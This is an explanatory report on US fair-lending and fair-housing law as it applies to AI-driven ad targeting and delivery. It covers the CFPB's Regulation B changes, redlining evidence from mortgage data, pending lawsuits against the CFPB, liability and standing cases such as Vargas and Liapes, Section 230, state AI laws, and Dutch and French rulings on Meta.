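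How the agent spends the money therefore matters, and the neutral options that suit a housing campaign, such as aiming for completed applications, work here too. The CFPB also says lenders may run programs for particular places or income levels, as long as everyone in those groups is eligible and the criteria are not proxies for protected traits. A lender that chose neighbourhoods because they were mostly Black would have a weaker defence, since the new rule covers proxies meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm one.

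Offering Black borrowers a cheaper loan would go further than advertising to them. It would probably be unlawful for a for-profit lender, because such lenders can no longer do this through a special purpose credit program.

A company that uses a racial target to correct a profitable skew in its audience can no longer say that it never considered race. Under the new rule, it may face greater legal risk than a company that leaves the same skew alone and can still make that claim, even though the corrected campaign reaches a more balanced audience.

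### Redlining and the mortgage map

Redlining means avoiding or underserving a neighbourhood because of the race of its residents. Investigators can often detect it from public data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications, including the census tract of the property, the applicant's race and sex, and whether the lender approved the loan.

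People who never apply don't appear in these records, but investigators can notice their absence by comparing the lender with similar ones, usually those with between half and twice as many applications. In an invented example, our Cleveland lender received 2,000 applications last year, and 60 of them (3%) were for homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods. At comparable lenders, 12% of applications were for homes in those neighbourhoods. At that rate, our lender would have received 240.

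The 9-point gap is more than 12 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A lack of demand is not a good explanation either, since other lenders found borrowers there. The gap might still reflect a difference in products, for example if our lender offers only very large loans.

The investigators would then map the lender's branches, loan officers and advertising. If an agent had chosen ten small circles to advertise in, as in the earlier example, they could get the locations from its log. If all ten circles avoided the Black neighbourhoods, that would help to explain the missing applications, but it would not by itself show that anyone intended the result.

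In 2023 the Justice Department used this kind of evidence in a $31 million settlement with City National Bank in Los Angeles. It alleged that other lenders received more than six times as many applications as City National from Los Angeles County's mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The bank had opened or acquired 11 branches in the previous 20 years, only one of them in such a neighbourhood.

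Dozens of redlining settlements relied partly on the old discouragement rule, according to a comment that the CFPB summarizes. The new rule removes that basis for cases about where a lender opens branches or advertises. The CFPB says redlining remains illegal, and under ECOA a lender still can't deliberately use applicants' neighbourhood as a stand-in for race to refuse them or charge them more. But if a lender never advertises in a neighbourhood, the government will have to rely mainly on the Fair Housing Act.

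Under that Act, the government could use the data and the map as evidence that the lender deliberately avoided Black neighbourhoods, or it could bring a disparate-impact claim. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that falling behind other lenders is not enough to prove disparate treatment under ECOA, but the CFPB left that question to the courts.

The method can miss discrimination if many lenders advertise through the same platform. If Meta's algorithm showed all their ads mainly to white people, every lender would receive few applications from Black neighbourhoods and none would stand out. The method also doesn't work for credit cards, because card issuers publish no comparable data and generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race.

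### The lawsuits

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first suit with BLDS and SolasAI in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts.

The plaintiffs also say that the CFPB exceeded its authority and failed to follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They further argue that the rule is invalid because the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, held his post unlawfully. If the court accepted that argument, it could throw out the rule without deciding what ECOA means.

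The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides are asking for a decision without a trial and will file arguments into January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge all three changes, as Rouzer (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They object to the change on discouragement because the old rule stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. Neither case appears to have a ruling as of early December.

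The courts could strike down one part of the rule and uphold another, and the CFPB wrote it so that the remaining parts would survive. To rule on the effects test, the courts have to decide what the statute means. The CFPB has a stronger position on discouragement, because Congress let it make rules that "in the judgment of the Bureau" are needed to carry out the Act. The plaintiffs may have to show that the CFPB used that judgment unreasonably, for example by failing to weigh the harm to people who would no longer hear about loans.

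A victory for the plaintiffs would restore the old wording but would not make federal agencies enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. People who applied for credit could still sue under the restored effects test, but those who never saw the ad would need an agency willing to bring their case.

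## Who can be held liable when no one chose the group?

Four businesses can contribute to a skewed campaign: the landlord or lender that pays for it, the agency that manages it, the vendor that supplies the AI agent and the platform that delivers the ads. Several of them can be liable for the same harm, even if none of them chose who would not see the ads.

No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether skewed ad delivery broke civil-rights law. The main rulings come from an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether the case may continue.

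### The landlord or lender

The advertiser is usually the easiest business to hold liable, because it owns the apartments or makes the loans. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), an interracial couple sued a real estate company and its owner, alleging that a company salesman had kept them from buying a house because of race. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act (FHA) follows the ordinary rules of vicarious liability. Under those rules, a company is liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work, whether or not it knew, but an owner isn't personally liable just for owning and running the company.

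Suppose the Cleveland company with 40 empty apartments hires a marketing agency, and an agency employee excludes Black neighbourhoods from the campaign. If the agency acts on the company's behalf and under its control, the company can be liable for that choice.

These rules are harder to apply to software because it isn't a person. The *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. So if the company's AI agent moves money away from a neighbourhood, a court would probably treat that as the company's own act. The company could not blame a rogue employee, but the plaintiff would still have to prove intent or an unjustified effect.

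The lawyer in National Mortgage Professional goes further, arguing that a lender is responsible under the FHA for how its referral partners sort leads, whoever wrote the sorting rules. That is sensible advice for a cautious lender, but *Meyer* doesn't clearly support it. If a business sells leads to twenty lenders and none of them controls its methods, it may not be an agent of any of them.

### The agency and the vendor

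An agency that writes a discriminatory housing ad can be held directly liable, because section 3604(c) applies to anyone who makes or publishes one. If the ad's content is harmless and only the delivery is skewed, the plaintiff has to argue that the agency helped make the apartments unavailable. That argument is stronger if the agency itself decided to seek the cheapest inquiries than if it only carried out the client's plan. Following a client's orders is not a defence in itself, since agents are generally responsible for their own wrongs.

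A Massachusetts case suggests that the vendor of an AI agent can face discrimination claims even if it never sees the ad or the apartments. In 2023 a federal judge let renters pursue Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent, which rented out no apartments but whose software scored rental applicants for landlords. The company settled the next year. But a vendor whose agent only moves an ad budget has less influence over who gets a home than SafeRent, which scored individual applicants.

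A contract can settle whether a company or its vendor bears the cost of a discrimination claim. National Mortgage Professional advises lenders to make vendors disclose every AI feature, pay for fair-housing claims that their designs cause, and impose the same terms on their subcontractors. A similar contract between a landlord and a vendor doesn't bind the renter. If she wins $300,000 from the landlord, the landlord has to pay her and then recover the money from the vendor, which may be bankrupt by then.

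### What did the company know?

An AI agent can find a proxy for race without anyone at the company knowing. Courts look for intent in people, and they generally treat a company as knowing what its employees know. A plaintiff who has to prove intent must therefore show it through how people built the system or what they did after seeing its results.

A California case shows how a system's design can be evidence of intent. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook because insurance ads had gone only to men or to younger people, including one that went only to men aged 30 to 49. She also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and sex even when an advertiser hadn't asked it to.

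A claim under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act generally requires intentional discrimination, and Facebook argued that its tools were neutral. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that tools expressly using age and sex are not neutral, and that the "quest for profit maximization" does not excuse prohibited discrimination. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the allegations were true. No later ruling appears to have been published.

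The same argument would apply to the earlier example of an agent that acts on Meta's cost figures for each sex. It would not apply to an agent that sees only ad costs by neighbourhood, unless someone chose those neighbourhoods because of race. A cautious company might therefore give the breakdown by sex to a separate monitoring tool but not to the agent that spends the money.

But monitoring can reveal discrimination, and knowing about it can affect liability. Under a 2016 HUD regulation, a person is directly liable for failing to correct discrimination by an employee or agent if the person knew or should have known about it. Whether "agent" in that rule includes software is untested. Under ordinary legal principles, though, a manager who ignores a warning is in a worse position than one who never received it.

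The AI agent's logs could help either side. National Mortgage Professional warns that a plaintiff can demand prompts and outputs under the federal rules of evidence-gathering, and that courts have already ordered companies to hand over records of AI use. Suppose a log contains these entries:

| Date | Entry | Who would cite it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | A manager tells the agent to find tenants cheaply and not to use race or sex | The company |
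| March 9 | The agent moves 60% of the budget to four areas with cheap inquiries | Both |
| March 16 | A monitor warns that the estimated Black share of inquiries has fallen from 30% to 18% | The plaintiff |
| April 27 | A manager opens the warning | The plaintiff |
| April 29 | The company restores the old areas | The company |

The company would argue that its instruction was neutral and that it made the repair within two days, while the plaintiff would point out that nobody read the warning for six weeks. Without the log, the company would have trouble proving good faith, and the plaintiff would have trouble proving what caused the drop.

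Deleting the log once a lawsuit is likely would be worse than either. Federal judges can penalize a party that loses electronic records it should have kept. If the party meant to hide the records, judges can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party.

Neither side should put too much weight on the reasons an agent gives for its choices, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what drove the decision. Replaying the decision with one input changed is better evidence.

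### Can a person sue over an ad she never saw?

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means she must have suffered a concrete, personal injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court can remedy. Two appeals courts have applied this test in cases about housing ads that the plaintiff never received.

The Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) concerned Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York who was looking for an apartment in Manhattan. She and a white friend sat side by side and searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria. The friend received more housing ads, in places Vargas preferred.

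Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., sued property managers that had aimed Facebook ads at people aged 50 or younger (*Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company*, Fourth Circuit, 2025). She had looked for their apartments only by scrolling through her News Feed.

| | *Vargas* | *Opiotennione* |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Facebook | Property managers |
| What the plaintiff did | Searched | Scrolled |
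| Comparison with another person | A friend's search, at the same time | None |
| Standing | Yes, by 2 to 1 | No, by 3 to 0 |
| Force of the ruling | Unpublished, so not binding precedent | Published and binding in its region |

The Ninth Circuit compared Vargas with the "testers" in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), people of different races who asked a landlord about apartments to see whether they got the same answer. She didn't have to name the ads she had missed, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them. The dissenting judge objected that the friend might have seen ordinary users' posts, which Facebook's ad tools don't affect, and that there might have been no suitable apartments to advertise. One pair of searches is weak evidence, since two people's results can differ for many reasons, but the majority thought it was enough to start a lawsuit.

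According to Law360's *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc*, the Supreme Court refused to hear Facebook's appeal in February 2024, and the case appeared to be heading for discovery, in which the two sides must exchange evidence.

Opiotennione argued that the companies had denied her an equal chance of seeing the ads. The Fourth Circuit answered that every person over 50 could say the same, and that nothing had happened to her personally. She had not asked the companies for information, and their apartments were on websites open to anyone. The companies had also aimed the ads at people with particular interests, such as pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm chose which members of the target group saw them. The judges therefore thought it speculative that she would have seen the ads without the age limit.

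That last point is a serious obstacle in cases of emergent skew. The Cleveland company's ads reached 1,500 of 10,000 Black renters and 4,000 of 10,000 white ones. If the same 5,500 views had been split evenly, 2,750 Black renters would have seen an ad, so the skew kept the ads from 1,250 of them. But 8,500 Black renters saw no ad, and nobody can tell which 1,250 would have seen one under an even split. The chance that any one of them missed out because of the skew is about 15%.

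In this example, the group is certainly harmed, but each member would probably have missed the ad anyway. If courts require a renter to show that she would have received the ad, even a perfect audit of the campaign might not help her.

A renter could improve her position by searching actively and comparing her results with someone else's, as Vargas did. She could also ask the landlord about vacancies, though a truthful answer would weaken her claim that she was denied information. Ohio lies outside both courts' regions, so neither ruling would bind a judge in Cleveland.

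Fair-housing organizations can sometimes sue in their own name, but the Supreme Court made this harder in 2024 when it held, in a case about abortion drugs, that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. State attorneys general usually don't need to find an individual who missed an ad, and state courts don't have to follow the federal test for standing. In *Liapes*, it was enough that the plaintiff used Facebook, wanted and qualified for the insurance, and could point to particular ads that had excluded her.

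### Does Section 230 protect the platform?

Platforms have a defence that advertisers lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a landlord posts an ad reading "no children", the landlord is liable for those words, but the website that displays them usually isn't.

A service loses this protection when it helps create or develop the unlawful content. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, because it required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw.

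The Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in *Vargas*. Facebook had created categories such as sex and number of children, sorted users into them, and given landlords menus for excluding groups. The company argued that the tools were neutral because every kind of advertiser could use them. The judges replied that Facebook had promoted them specifically to housing advertisers, with "success stories" from a developer and a mortgage lender.

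*Vargas* was about targeting tools, most of which Meta has since withdrawn for housing ads. The California court in *Liapes* extended the reasoning to ad delivery. It held that Facebook is "more akin to a content developer" when its algorithm learns a user's age and sex and uses them to send or withhold ads.

The law professor Eric Goldman calls the conclusion "shocking" in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023). He says the court treated publishing an ad as if it were selling in a shop, and ignored that life insurers routinely set prices by age and sex. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) objects that some correlation between delivery and protected traits is inevitable on a service with so many users and auctions. It argues that platforms face something close to automatic liability if such correlations count as evidence of intent.

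ICLE's objection would be strong against a case built on statistics alone. Liapes also alleged that the algorithm used age and sex directly, and the court treated the skew only as supporting evidence. Her case therefore offers little help to plaintiffs challenging a system that never receives the protected trait.

A case in Washington, D.C., comes closer to that situation. In the *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights organization, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users, the pattern that Imana and colleagues found in their 2024 audit. The Center says Meta does this because of users' race or proxies for it. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, this is one of the few cases about delivery alone.

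Judge Yvonne Williams let all the claims proceed on July 24, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She ruled that Section 230 protects Meta only from harms that originate in other people's content. The alleged harm came from Meta's own steering of the college ads, not from what the ads said. It made no difference that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

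She also accepted the disparate-impact claim, because the complaint linked a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a racial difference in who saw the ads. Meta can still dispute the facts or try to justify the practice. No later ruling on these questions appears to have been published.

The center sued under the District's consumer-protection law, which lets public-interest organizations sue on behalf of a group of consumers. The center named Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District as that group, and the judge thought this was sufficient. Opiotennione had relied partly on the same District laws, but she sued as an individual in federal court and failed the federal standing test.

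Consumer law gave the center a second claim. Meta tells users that it matches ads to them by relevance and value, and the center says this is misleading if race plays a part. To win, the center doesn't have to prove that any particular person was misled. A lender could face a similar problem if it promised that "everyone sees our best rates" while its agent showed different people different loans.

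Other judges may not follow these rulings. In cases about harmful posts and videos, federal appeals courts disagree on whether recommending content by algorithm is part of ordinary publishing. The Third Circuit let a claim over TikTok's recommendations proceed in 2024, but the Fourth Circuit held in 2025 that Section 230 protected Facebook's.

Section 230 still defeats many suits over fraudulent ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a case about fake investment advisers because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta helped create the ads, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*. In another case, about ads for counterfeit goods, the judge noted that nobody had called the ads discriminatory, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits*. A platform's choice of who sees an ad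 usually doesn't make the ad false, but it may be the whole violation when the complaint is that some people were left out.

The Section 230 defence could weaken further as platforms write more of the ads. If Meta's software produces the headline and picture that a renter objects to, Meta will find it harder to argue that the content came entirely from someone else. Either way, a landlord or lender can't use Section 230 to avoid liability for its own ad.

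### What the states add

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. The guidance covers housing and lending, among other fields (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). It doesn't create new law, but companies can expect investigations in those states to continue despite a federal retreat.

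State laws differ most on whether unintended effects count:

| State | Relevant law | Does it reach unintended effects? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Law Against Discrimination and a December 2025 rule | Yes |
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Yes, as enacted |
| New York | FAIR Business Practices Act | Possibly, as an "unfair" practice |
| California | Unruh Civil Rights Act | Generally no, though effects can be evidence of intent |
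| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act | No, an effect alone doesn't prove intent |

New Jersey has most directly addressed companies that blame their software. In January 2025, its attorney general and civil-rights division published guidance on automated tools that help decide who gets an apartment or a mortgage. A business that uses such a tool can violate state law even if it didn't mean to discriminate and another company built the tool. The state then set out its disparate-impact standards in the rule that the Mortgage Bankers Association is now challenging in court.

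New York's governor signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on December 19, 2025. It lets the attorney general pursue unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, including by out-of-state companies whose conduct affects people in New York. An article in National Mortgage Professional predicts that a national lender's social media campaign will now fall under the attorney general's authority, though its author had found no public state settlement from 2025 or 2026 about AI-driven mortgage marketing.

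Colorado's law covers AI systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including those on housing and the cost or terms of a loan. It requires documentation, risk management, impact assessments and notice to people who receive an adverse decision. An agent that chooses whether to offer someone a cheap loan or a costly one could be covered. It is less clear whether the law covers an agent that only decides who sees an ad, because the ad comes before any decision about a particular borrower.

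The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Stapleton and Bomberger (2026), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*. State and federal officials had asked for a delay until January 2027. The law may have changed again, so a lender should check its current text and start date before relying on the 2024 version.

Texas took the opposite approach. Stapleton and Bomberger report that its legislature narrowed the bill before passing it, so that the law forbids only intentional discrimination. An agent running the same campaign in both states could therefore expose a lender to a state claim in New Jersey but not in Texas. Federal housing law would still apply in both.

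### The Dutch and French decisions

European equality bodies have gone further than any American court by ruling on the evidence. Eight months after the Dutch ruling of February 2025 on Facebook's job ads, the French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion. It called the system indirect discrimination, roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact. Both cases drew on Global Witness's test ads.

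Neither body had to find that Meta intended the result. Organizations brought both complaints, so neither case depended on a woman who could name a job ad she had missed. But the decisions don't bind Meta as a court judgment would. The French body could only recommend changes to Meta's system and ask the company for a report within three months, and Meta said it disagreed.
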